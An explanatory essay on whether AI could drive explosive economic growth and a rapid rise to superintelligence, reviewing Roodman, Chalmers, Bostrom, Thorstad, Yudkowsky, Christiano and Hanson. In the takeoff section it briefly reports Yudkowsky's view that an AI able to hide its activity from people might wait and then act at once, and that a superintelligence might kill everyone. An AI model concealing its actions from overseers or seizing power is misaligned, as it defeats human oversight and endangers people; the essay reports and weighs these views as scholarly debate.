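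*A note on historical economic growth*, on the blog Cold Takes, gives two possible explanations for the fast growth of the past 200 years. Growth may have accelerated continuously, or a new mode of growth may have appeared. Roodman modelled the first possibility and Hanson the second.

Roodman added random shocks to the hyperbolic equation, so that a plague or an early invention could affect all later growth. He fitted the model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and used it to simulate thousands of alternative histories. In a sample of twenty, one economy exploded by 3000 BC, while others had not exploded by AD 5000.

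In Roodman's preferred version of the model, the exponent e is about 0.55. Starting from the real economy of 2019, the median date of infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side, and the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. Roodman did not take this literally, since infinite output is physically impossible. That probability also holds only if the model is correct, which is the main thing in doubt.

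Most of the historical figures fall near the middle of the simulated range, as expected, because the model was fitted to them. In a harder test, Roodman fitted it only to the data before each date and then compared its simulations with the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, and since 1990 it has been unusually low by comparison. The model therefore predicts neither the speed of industrialisation nor the steadiness of recent growth.

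The predicted date of the explosion has also moved later. With data only up to 2000, Roodman's median date was 2031, and adding another 19 years of data delayed it by 16 years, to 2047. On the simple curve he drew towards 2047, world output would be about $130 trillion in 2026 at 1990 prices, roughly three-quarters more than in 2019, but output has grown far less than that.

Another weakness is that the output record largely repeats the population record. Before about 1800, most people lived close to subsistence, so estimates of total output mainly reflect the number of people. For 10,000 BC, Roodman multiplied 4 million people by $400 each. Much of the acceleration in his data therefore comes from the loop that has since broken. When he used income per person instead, the model fit worse, and the median simulated economy exploded by 6600 BC.

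Roodman also warned that the same forces could produce a collapse. He built a separate model without random shocks, in which the economy reinvests its output in people, machines, education and technology. He then added natural resources that renew slowly and that production uses up. Growth exploded about a thousand years sooner, because resources increased at first. The boom then exhausted them, and output fell to almost nothing. He hoped this was unrealistic, partly because people in the model never change their behaviour as resources run out. He concluded that an economy whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable, and may crash as well as boom.

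### Kurzweil's law and Modis's objections

Kurzweil argued that technological change accelerates because technology speeds up its own development, which he called the *law of accelerating returns*. He supported this with lists of milestones, from the origin of life to the computer, with shrinking gaps between them. He also argued that computing power has grown exponentially through several kinds of hardware, and that the growth rate has risen.

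A curve whose growth rate rises exponentially over time is a *double exponential*. It soon outgrows any ordinary exponential, but it never reaches infinity on a particular date, as Roodman points out about a population model with the same shape. Because Kurzweil's curve has no such breaking point, he had to date his singularity by judging how much computing power would be enough to transform human life, then using the curve to estimate when that amount would arrive.

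The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis objected to the choice of milestones, which Sandberg also saw as a weakness of such lists. No agreed rule determines whether the printing press matters as much as the first animals. Someone who remembers one great event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10 would see gaps of 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which looks like a steady acceleration towards the present. A person in 1700 who remembered events in the same way would have seen the same acceleration towards 1700.

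Modis also argued that exponential growth in the real world is the early part of an S-curve, like the logistic curve that Sandberg described for knowledge. Kurzweil accepted this for individual technologies but replied that a new one takes over when the old one levels off, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. Modis answered that the whole succession should follow a larger S-curve.

This question is hard to settle from the data. On a logistic curve, a quantity at 1% of its ceiling grows only 1% more slowly than it would on an exponential, a difference far too small to detect in a list of historical events. Growth does have limits, but the early part of the curve does not reveal where they are. Modis therefore cannot show that progress will level off before machines surpass people, and Kurzweil cannot show that it won't.

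### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2021) asked what economic statistics should look like if a singularity were near. He explained in a 2017 draft that in a singularity, advances in computing and AI would cross some boundary, after which economic growth would rise sharply.

His main question was how easily computers can replace other inputs, such as workers. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*. If it is above 1, businesses respond to cheaper computers by buying so many more that computers take a growing share of total income. If it is below 1, that share falls, and the work that only people can do limits the growth of the whole economy.

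*Failed Singularity Model*, on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, describes a simulation in which the number of workers stays constant, capital becomes 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1.25. At that rate, capital becomes ten times as productive in about 24 years. If capital starts with a third of all income, its share rises to about 44% over that time. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same improvement would cut its share to about 5%. With an elasticity of 1.25, economic growth speeds up even though the rate of innovation never changes.

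Nordhaus derived six predictions from this kind of model. One was that productivity growth should be accelerating, but *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post summarising his paper, reports that it was slowing. Another was that the share of income going to capital should be rising towards 100%. Hanson, using an earlier version of the paper, counted four predictions that failed and two that passed. According to the forum post, Nordhaus's tests suggest that no singularity will arrive before 2100.

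The tests are good evidence that information technology had not started an economic explosion by the time he collected his data. They are weaker evidence about the rest of the century, because extending them to 2100 assumes that the economy will respond to future AI much as it responded to earlier computers.

### What is missing without a mechanism

The same history can support opposite forecasts. The economist Thomas Philippon finds that productivity grows by roughly equal amounts each year rather than by equal percentages, apart from a few occasions when the amount changed, such as around 1930. If this continues, living standards will keep improving but the growth rate will approach zero. Hanson, by contrast, expects an economy that doubles in weeks. Each model fits much of the past reasonably well, so fit alone is a poor way to choose between them.

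Knowing the mechanism behind a trend shows what has to stay true for the trend to continue. In Roodman's explanation of hyperbolic growth, ideas are the crucial input, since one person can use an idea without leaving less of it for anyone else. He imagines an economy in which one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology produces one unit of output. Doubling the first three inputs doubles output, and doubling technology as well doubles it again, to 4. If the economy then adds 4 units to each input, every input triples from 2 to 6 and output rises ninefold to 36. Adding 36 units to each input in the next round would raise output to 1,764.

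This works only if the economy can turn output into more of every important input. It can still build more factories, but since fertility fell, greater wealth has not produced more workers. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* describes how AI might change this. If machines could replace workers, the economy could use its output to build more machines, which would produce more output. Coefficient Giving also argues that, even without a trusted theory, the large changes in growth over history justify assigning some probability to another. That is reasonable, but it does not indicate when the next change will come.

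Even a repaired loop might not lead to an explosion. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, objects that such models depend on a "knife edge". If returns to additional inputs diminish even slightly, growth eventually slows, but if they increase even slightly, output goes to infinity. The date also depends heavily on e, the exponent in the hyperbolic equation. In the example that reached infinity after 100 years, lowering e from 1 to 0.1 would delay this to 1,000 years, and at 0 it would never happen. Historical data cannot provide the right value for an economy run by machines, because people did the research and most of the other skilled work in every economy on record.

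## Why would superintelligence follow soon after human-level AI?

Forecasters who expect a quick rise to superintelligence can't rely on the historical record alone, so they argue from the way one generation of machines might build the next. Chalmers gave a careful version of this argument in his 2010 paper. It has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
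3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"AI" here means a machine at least as intelligent as the average person, and "AI+" means one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, means a machine whose intelligence is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person's as that person's is beyond a mouse's. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades, though Chalmers thought "within years" would not be unreasonable for the latter.

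All three premises hold only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. If people were able to build AI+ but decided not to, that would not refute the argument.

### Premise 1: there will be AI

Chalmers offered two reasons to expect human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it much faster.

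Some critics deny that any computer could match human thought. The physicist Roger Penrose argued that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary program can reproduce. Chalmers replied that engineers might then build a machine that uses the same processes, since his argument does not require an ordinary computer. John Searle and Ned Block objected that a simulated brain might behave intelligently without having a mind. Chalmers answered by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a machine that produced the discoveries of a superintelligence would transform the world whether or not it understood them.

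The argument from evolution is weaker. Evolution may have needed a lot of luck to produce human intelligence, and people could only ever observe a case in which it succeeded.

Many critics of the singularity deny that machines will reach the human level soon, but others do not rely on this objection. David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. Toby Walsh, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), even predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. Chalmers himself was more cautious in 2010, when he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

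### Premise 2: from AI to AI+

The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method *extendible* if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but it is not obviously extendible, because getting better at conceiving children does not make them more intelligent. Brain simulation has the same drawback, since simulating an ordinary brain more accurately would not make it more intelligent. Machine learning does seem extendible, because developers who reached human level with it could then try a better learning algorithm or longer training.

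Walsh doubted that this would be easy. Learning algorithms often reach a ceiling on a task, after which further adjustment doesn't help. He also pointed out that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had become very good at recognising speech but no better at improving itself, and that people had made all the improvements to the method.

This is a fair warning about self-improvement, but premise 2 does not require self-improvement, because people could do all the work of getting from AI to AI+. Walsh's observation is also out of date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research group Forethought, lists minor cases in which AI has since helped to improve AI, including a more efficient method of matrix multiplication, which makes up much of the arithmetic in a neural network.

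Walsh also complained that believers in the singularity treat human intelligence as a special tipping point. Copernicus and Darwin showed that people are less special than they had thought, and he expected AI to show the same. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that the human level is special because a person with unlimited time and paper could compute anything that a computer can. But a very simple computer with unlimited memory can do this too, so the reply does not show that anything changes at the human level. Walsh's point supports premise 2, because if the human level is not special, there is no particular reason for progress to stop there.

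Progress might stop at human-level AI if people were already near the limit of possible intelligence. Walsh listed several kinds of limit, from the speed of light to problems that no computer can solve, but saw no reason to think that human intelligence is close to any of them. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had only just reached the maximum. A machine could also be better than people at solvable problems without being able to solve the unsolvable ones.

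### Premise 3: the proportionality thesis

The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that whenever designers become more intelligent, their skill at designing intelligent machines grows in proportion. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, that machine can build another that is 10% more intelligent again, and so on. After n generations, intelligence is 1.1^n times its starting level, which is about 117 times after fifty generations.

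Now suppose that a 10% gain leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The machines keep improving forever, but their total gain never exceeds about 21%, because the product 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × ... approaches a limit of about 1.21.

Halving is a severe assumption. In the table, every series starts with a 10% gain, and each later gain is smaller than the last by a fixed percentage:

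| Change in the gain each generation | Multiple of the start after 50 generations | Eventual ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 117 | None |
| 2% smaller | 22 | About 130 |
| 5% smaller | 6 | 7 |
| 10% smaller | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 50% smaller | 1.21 | 1.21 |

A small change in the rate of decline therefore determines whether the process ends in something like AI++ or in machines a few times more capable than their first designers. Nobody can measure this rate directly before the process begins, but economists' estimates of the returns to AI research give some indication of it.

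Chalmers regarded diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. Using Alan Turing as an example, he replied that relatively small differences in design ability among people seem to lead to large differences in what they design, such as "the difference between a computer and nothing of importance".

Thorstad objects that this example comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that later gains would be as large. Thorstad also objects that the example depends on treating intelligence and skill at design as the same thing. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they could not have designed a computer. Both objections are right. They don't refute the proportionality thesis, but they leave very little evidence for it.

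Chalmers also had a more modest version of the thesis, which does not have to hold for every possible machine or indefinitely. If superintelligence means a hundred times human ability, 49 generations are enough if each improves on the last by 10%.

### What is 10% more intelligence?

The phrase "10% more intelligent" has no clear meaning without a unit. Walsh noted that exponential growth on one scale is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the value by the same factor. Chalmers accepted this and said that the argument is interesting only on a scale that roughly fits ordinary judgments of intelligence.

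He also gave a version that refers to two abilities, G and H, instead of intelligence. G amplifies itself, meaning that any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. H is an ability people care about, and a large enough increase in G always produces some increase in H. For example, G might be skill at programming and H might be skill at scientific reasoning. If people can build a machine whose G is greater than their own, G will explode and H will rise with it.

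This version's assumptions are easier to check, because we can test programming ability. But somebody still has to show that H follows G. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that an excellent result on one kind of task does not justify assuming broad ability. An explosion in programming ability might then produce a machine that is superhuman at code and poor at law or medicine. Chalmers replied that a brilliant programmer who lacks a talent for science might still build a machine that has it. This is plausible, but he considered it an open question how closely such abilities are linked.

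### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Computer chips kept improving at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry devoted far more people and money to them. By 2014, the same research effort achieved about an eighteenth as much as in 1971.

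Replacing human researchers with machines would remove one cause of this decline. People have to spend more and more time learning what others have already discovered, whereas a machine can store it all. But machines would also make the easy discoveries first, so the remaining ones would still get harder.

Yampolskiy pointed out that shrinking gains can still add up to infinity. For example, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit. But it grows slowly, taking 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 10^43 to pass 100. A process of unlimited improvement can therefore still be much too slow to produce an intelligence explosion.

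Bottlenecks could also delay superintelligence. If nine-tenths of the work in a project becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the project is only ten times faster. Building chip factories or mining raw materials may be hard to speed up, even if AI makes thinking much faster.

Yudkowsky considered a similar case in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He imagined AI researchers whose minds run a thousand times faster while their computers stay the same, and guessed that progress might be 50 times faster. That would be right only if no more than about 2% of the present work could not be sped up. If the share were 10%, the limit would be Thorstad's factor of ten. Neither percentage comes from data. But even a tenfold speed-up would turn thirty years of research into three, so a bottleneck that rules out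 infinite growth can still permit a very fast rise.

Thorstad's last objection is that machines' performance has risen much more slowly than their computing power. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who looked at chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements.

This result depends partly on the scale. Chess uses Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent. Walsh's point about scales applies here too, this time against a sceptic. However, nobody has shown that the odds of winning are better than the rating for judging whether a machine could design its successor.

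### When the designers get faster

A machine could also speed up progress without becoming any more intelligent. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out this *speed explosion* in 1985. Suppose that designers need two years of their own time to double the speed of a computer, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the newest computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast and finish the next two years of work in one calendar year. The steps take:

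2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

On this assumption, speed becomes infinite after four years. After ten doublings, the designers think 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and have a day and a half left before the four years are up. They must then design, manufacture and install the next computer in about 17 hours.

Chalmers combined the two explosions by supposing that each generation is also 10% more intelligent. All fifty generations in the earlier example would then fit into four years, but the last would have about a ten-millionth of a second to do its work. Chalmers acknowledged that physical limits would stop this process long before then, and claimed only that speed and intelligence might rise far beyond the human level before reaching a limit.

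Manufacturing time would probably limit the speedup even sooner. If each new computer takes three months to build however fast its designers think, successive doublings take 2.25, 1.25 and 0.75 years, and so on, but never less than three months. Ten doublings then take about six and a half years instead of four. Speed still grows exponentially, but it never becomes infinite.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows more generally that ability can reach infinity on a particular date only if the *generation time*, the time one pass through the loop takes, rapidly approaches zero. If the generation time is fixed, ability remains finite at every date, however large the improvement in each generation.

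The paper also gives an equation for a double exponential, the kind of curve that Kurzweil used:

dA/dt = A × log A

A is the machines' ability and t is time. If A starts at 2, it reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, but it is always finite. So showing that ability cannot become infinite does not show that it will grow slowly. Any such equation would stop fitting at some point, but it could still describe a very large rise before then.

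### Copies, speed and spare hardware

Human-level machines would have several advantages over people that require no new ideas. Yampolskiy lists some: machines can work without sleep, developers can copy them and edit their code, and owners can add memory and processors. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports Bostrom's argument that a machine might think up to a million times faster than a person.

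The most important reason may be that AI can be copied. A human researcher needs more than twenty years of upbringing and education, but a company could copy a trained program in minutes. In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Crivello expects that once someone builds a suitable AI, people will be able to "flip a switch, and get a million more of it".

Suppose a company has enough computers to run 100,000 copies of one researcher, each at ten times human speed. It would get a million researcher-years of work every year. If the field previously employed 10,000 people, this would be a hundredfold increase. That is more than enough to make up for an eighteenfold fall in productivity like the one in chip research. But the company can do this only once, and would then need more computers or more efficient programs to increase its workforce again.

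A million copies might also achieve much less than a million times what one copy could. In 1999 Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people at chess who discussed their moves in an online forum. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that human minds combine badly because speech is slow. Crivello gives the example of 1.2 million people who took 394 hours to finish a Pokémon game together, when a single child needs about 25. Machines could exchange information much faster than these crowds, but neither example shows how well machines would cooperate.

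Walsh objected to relying on speed at all. He wrote, borrowing Vinge's example, that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy replied that a dog might learn chess after thousands of years of training, which nobody has tried. That seems unlikely, and Walsh's objection can be answered without it. A dog lacks the ability to play chess, but people of ordinary human intelligence have already improved AI many times. Machines with the same intelligence but greater speed could do this work sooner. They might achieve in years what would take human researchers centuries, though they would not go beyond what those researchers could achieve given enough time.

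### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's 2014 book puts these considerations into one equation:

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the amount of effort that goes into improving an AI system, weighted by the quality of that effort. *Recalcitrance* is how much effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Copies of the system and faster hardware increase optimisation power. Recalcitrance rises if good ideas become harder to find.

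Suppose the machine does the research itself, so that optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence, I. The result then depends on recalcitrance. In each row below, I starts at 1 and initially grows at 10% a year:

| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance | Rate of change | I after 5 years | After 9 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion | 0.1 × I² | 2 | 10 | Infinite |
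| Stays the same | 0.1 × I | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.72 |
| Rises in proportion | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| Rises as the square | 0.1 / I | 1.41 | 1.67 | 1.73 |

Bostrom's most dramatic model uses the assumption in the first row and also supposes that people continue to contribute to improving the machine. Thorstad reports that intelligence in this model doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures follow if the machine initially contributes exactly as much as people do, and if people working alone would have doubled its intelligence in 18 months.

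Bostrom suggested several ways in which recalcitrance might fall, making improvement easy, such as letting a machine read the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad replies that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and that this knowledge "has only taken us so far". Bostrom also suggested that one clever idea about software might be the only thing missing. This is possible, but he gave no evidence that it is likely.

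His historical argument is that the capacity of computer systems doubled every 18 months under Moore's law, and if the effort to improve them stayed constant, recalcitrance must have fallen as capacity rose. Thorstad objects that the effort did not stay constant, since each doubling came to need eighteen times as much research. He also objects that capacity is not the same as intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

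The first correction weakens the historical argument less than it seems to. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit, not to double the total. Between 1971 and 2014, at one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three million times. If research effort rose only eighteenfold, the effort behind each additional transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000. If transistors were units of intelligence, recalcitrance would therefore have fallen steeply, as Bostrom assumed. But they are not, so Thorstad's second correction is enough to defeat the historical argument. It shows that chips are a poor guide to recalcitrance, but doesn't establish that recalcitrance will rise.

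### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked a similar question in terms of investment. An AI can use its intelligence to find more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which give it more intelligence to use in the same way. He calls these gains *returns on cognitive reinvestment* and considers whether they are large enough to sustain the process.

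He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Fermi to shut it down safely after 28 minutes. It was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the other neutrons alone had produced the same gain, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The time each round takes can therefore matter as much as the gain. An AI that rewrites its own program or rents more computers benefits quickly, but one that has to build a chip factory must wait.

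Yudkowsky warned that uranium atoms are not intelligent and that he was not arguing by analogy. An AI could also look for a way around an obstacle, which uranium cannot. He used k to compare three possible futures:

- **Fizzle (k below 1):** An AI needs exponentially more computing power for each equal gain. If work w brings a return of log(w), then 1,000 units of work return about 6.91. Adding this return to the original work raises the next return by only a tenth of one per cent, and later rounds add almost nothing.
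- **Combustion (k slightly above 1):** AI speeds up the world economy gradually, because no single machine contributes more than a tiny part of total progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, with whom he had debated the subject.
- **Explosion (k well above 1):** The first AI with sustainable returns improves itself quickly by using software and hardware that are immediately available. By the time it runs out of these, it is clever enough to invent better technology.

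Yudkowsky's evidence for the third possibility comes from human evolution. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If each improvement in intelligence had been exponentially harder than the last, the later step should have taken much longer. He called this argument "incredibly oversimplified" but thought a fuller analysis led to roughly the same conclusion. In the MIRI reply, he added that human ancestors' brains kept growing for millions of years. Large brains have biological drawbacks, so natural selection should have stopped enlarging them once the drawbacks outweighed the extra benefit.

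He also argued that agriculture, science and computers made humanity much more capable, but people could never reinvest the gains in faster brains. An AI could do the equivalent, so he expected its capabilities to grow much faster than humanity's.

The evolutionary evidence counts against the fizzle, at least up to the human level. Natural selection did not get better at design over time, yet its progress did not slow dramatically. But the evidence comes from one line of ancestors, which we know about because it succeeded. It also ends at the human level, where premise 3 begins. Better brains might have been fairly easy for evolution to find up to that level and much harder to find beyond it.

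### Can one machine outrun a civilisation?

François Chollet, the creator of the Keras software for neural networks, rejected the idea of a runaway increase in machine intelligence in his essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment, an upbringing and a culture as well as a brain. Children who grow up without human contact do not develop normal human abilities, and people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. In his view, the environment limits intelligence more than the brain does, so a better brain alone would change little. No single person has ever designed an intelligence greater than their own, and he expected that no single AI would either. He thought civilisation might, but it has been improving itself for thousands of years without causing an intelligence explosion.

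Chollet argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered with an example about two forecasters predicting coin tosses. One always predicts a 73% chance of heads. The other uses Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of heads at (M + 1) / (M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails, or about 67% after 150 heads and 75 tails. The first forecaster does well with one kind of coin, while the second soon does well with any biased coin. Neither beats chance if the tosses have no pattern, but the real world is full of patterns, so some methods are much more general than others in practice.

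When discussing culture, Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program. Human players had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and nobody could have rediscovered it alone and then beaten a professional. By playing only against itself, AlphaGo Zero learned in three days to play far better than any person. Yudkowsky also doubted that the most gifted people show what a machine could do, because all human brains have much the same design. Chimpanzees' inability to build rockets was likewise no guide to whether humans could reach the Moon.

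AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine does not always need human culture. But a computer can play millions of games of Go quickly, whereas progress in medicine or chemistry depends on slow experiments, so Chollet's claim is much stronger for these fields.

The argument is weaker as a claim about culture in general, because much of human culture is in writing, which machines can read. If it takes a civilisation to design a greater intelligence, a million cooperating copies of a human-level machine might form one, and the failure of individual people to do it alone would then not show that the machines would fail.

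Chollet also claimed that science advances at a linear pace even though people invest exponentially more in it. He wrote that physicists made no more progress between 1950 and 2000 than in the previous fifty years. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent history, but blamed human bureaucracy and expected a single AI to avoid the problem. He also cited the exponential growth of the world economy. This is weak evidence against Chollet, because the economy grew while adding more and more workers, machines and researchers, so its growth does not show that a fixed amount of research would keep producing exponential gains.

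In an AI Podcast Clips interview, François Chollet accepted that recursive self-improvement is real and that people can accelerate any kind of problem-solving. But he objected that when one part of a system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck. This objection is close to Thorstad's position, and it is more persuasive than denying that general intelligence exists.

### Which premises survive?

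Premises 1 and 2 hold up well. Most of the objections to premise 2 show that getting beyond the human level might take hard work by people, which Chalmers allowed for. Premise 3 is much weaker. The ability to copy AI systems and run them on faster hardware gives good reason to expect more research, and probably machines well above the human level. But the gains would have to continue for many generations without shrinking much to produce machines as far above us as we are above mice, and nobody has shown that they would.

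The answer also depends on what "soon" means. Thorstad calculates that intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold at 2% a year, but only twenty if it doubled every two years. Steady doubling would therefore be enough for superintelligence "within decades", and much of his case is against faster growth than that. Bostrom thought it highly likely that the whole takeoff would take between minutes and years. Thorstad is right that such a claim needs strong evidence, which the arguments so far do not provide. They leave superintelligence within decades as a serious possibility and do not rule out a shorter time.

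Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational. People might not want to build AI+, or might prevent others from building it. The first AI+ might also decide that a more intelligent successor was not in its interest. Chalmers discussed prevention with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy. Their consensus was that the United States would not try to stop the research, because that would make a foreign power more likely to get there first.

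## How sudden would a rapid takeoff be?

Chalmers allowed decades for the rise from human-level AI to superintelligence, while Bostrom thought it would probably take between minutes and years. Besides how long a takeoff would last, people who argue about a "fast" takeoff often disagree about whether progress would jump or stay continuous, and whether one project would get far ahead of all the others. These three things can vary separately. If the amount of research done by AI systems doubled every month, it would rise about a thousandfold in ten months without any jump. And if ten companies all had the same systems, none would pull ahead.

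### Minutes, months or decades

Bostrom distinguished three speeds of takeoff. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* notes that the speed affects which responses are feasible. Governments could set up new institutions during a slow takeoff, but in a fast one they would have to rely on whatever they already had.

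The essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* dismisses a takeoff of hours or days as absurd because scientific and engineering projects take much longer. This is true of human projects, and the essay grants that human-level AI might change it to some degree. Even so, a machine that became superintelligent overnight would have to do so almost entirely through better software.

### Christiano's economic test

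In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expected a slow takeoff.

To double in n years, output must grow by 2^(1/n) − 1 each year:

| Time to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
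| 1 year | 100% |

World output has never grown at close to 19% a year. Even the 15-year doubling time that Hanson gave for the modern economy corresponds to annual growth of less than 5%. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore be the fastest growth in history, and it could still be over quickly. If growth started at 3% and doubled every year, to 6%, 12%, 24%, 48% and 96%, output would more than double between the start of the second year and the end of the fifth, before any one-year doubling began. This would count as slow, although growth would rise from an ordinary rate to nearly 100% within six years.

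The forum post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that people will predictably take "slow" to mean that AI is further away. It suggests "smooth" and "sharp" instead. These are better names because Christiano's test is mainly about whether the world passes through intermediate stages.

Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, checked whether the world economy had ever skipped such a stage. He looked for periods in which output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. He found two, one from 10,000 to 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, and the other from 4000 to 3000 BC. The records for the earlier period are sparse. The Industrial Revolution is not on his list, so even that was a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense.

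### Would a slightly worse AI change the world first?

Christiano's main argument is that people usually build a worse version of something before a better one. If an AI only slightly less capable than a superintelligence would also transform the economy, growth should reach 30% a year before it reaches 3,000%.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section with Christiano, its author. He accepted that a slightly worse AI would exist, but not that its effect would be almost as large. An hour before Fermi's reactor first sustained a chain reaction, it was almost able to do so but produced very little power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but those prototypes did not fly 80% slower. Yudkowsky also expected incentives to change abruptly, because an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have good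 reason to wait, while one that could hide everything might act at once.

These examples show that smooth technical progress can have sudden effects, but not how often it does, and Yudkowsky could choose the cases that suited him. By contrast, ordinary technologies such as cars and computers were useful in crude forms for decades while engineers improved them.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed most about what the difference between humans and chimpanzees implies for AI. Human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, but only humans build nuclear power stations. Christiano argued that evolution never selected chimpanzees for such abilities, whereas AI developers try to make each version of their product more useful, so they should find the intermediate stages that evolution missed. Yudkowsky replied that evolution did not select humans for building power stations either. He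 argued that a fairly small change in design had given humans a very wide range of abilities, so such changes must exist, and AI researchers might come across one.

Yudkowsky is right that this is possible. But people with modern brains lived for a very long time before they built anything like a power station, so the change in brain design was not enough without accumulated knowledge. An AI could learn much of that knowledge from books, which would shorten the delay, though perhaps not to a negligible length.

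Yudkowsky did not expect growth to reach 3,000% a year either. He expected it to stay at roughly 5% until a superintelligence killed everyone within seconds. He thought regulation and slow adoption would keep weaker systems from affecting the economy much, since designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day does not help if approval takes months. An economic test therefore can't distinguish a jump in ability from a jump in use. If AI improved steadily for thirty years but businesses and governments hardly used it until the end, output would not show the intermediate stages.

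A report for Open Philanthropy avoids part of this problem by measuring what AI could do rather than what people use it for. In the report, takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could automate all of them. A ban on AI lawyers would affect Christiano's measure but not this one. However, this measure is harder to check than output, which anyone can look up, because forecasters must judge whether AI "could readily" do a job that nobody has given it.

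### One team or the whole economy?

A debate that began on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 centered on whether one project would pull ahead. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) republished the posts with the transcript of a live debate from 2011.

Yudkowsky thought a single AI might improve itself so much within weeks or hours that it became far more capable than everything around it. It might belong to a small team with a few good ideas, so people summed up this scenario as "a brain in a box in a basement". Hanson expected many AI systems, along with their owners and the surrounding economy, to improve together by trading what they had learned. Both men expected very rapid growth, and Hanson had forecast an economy that doubles in weeks. They disagreed about whether that growth would be spread widely or concentrated in one place.

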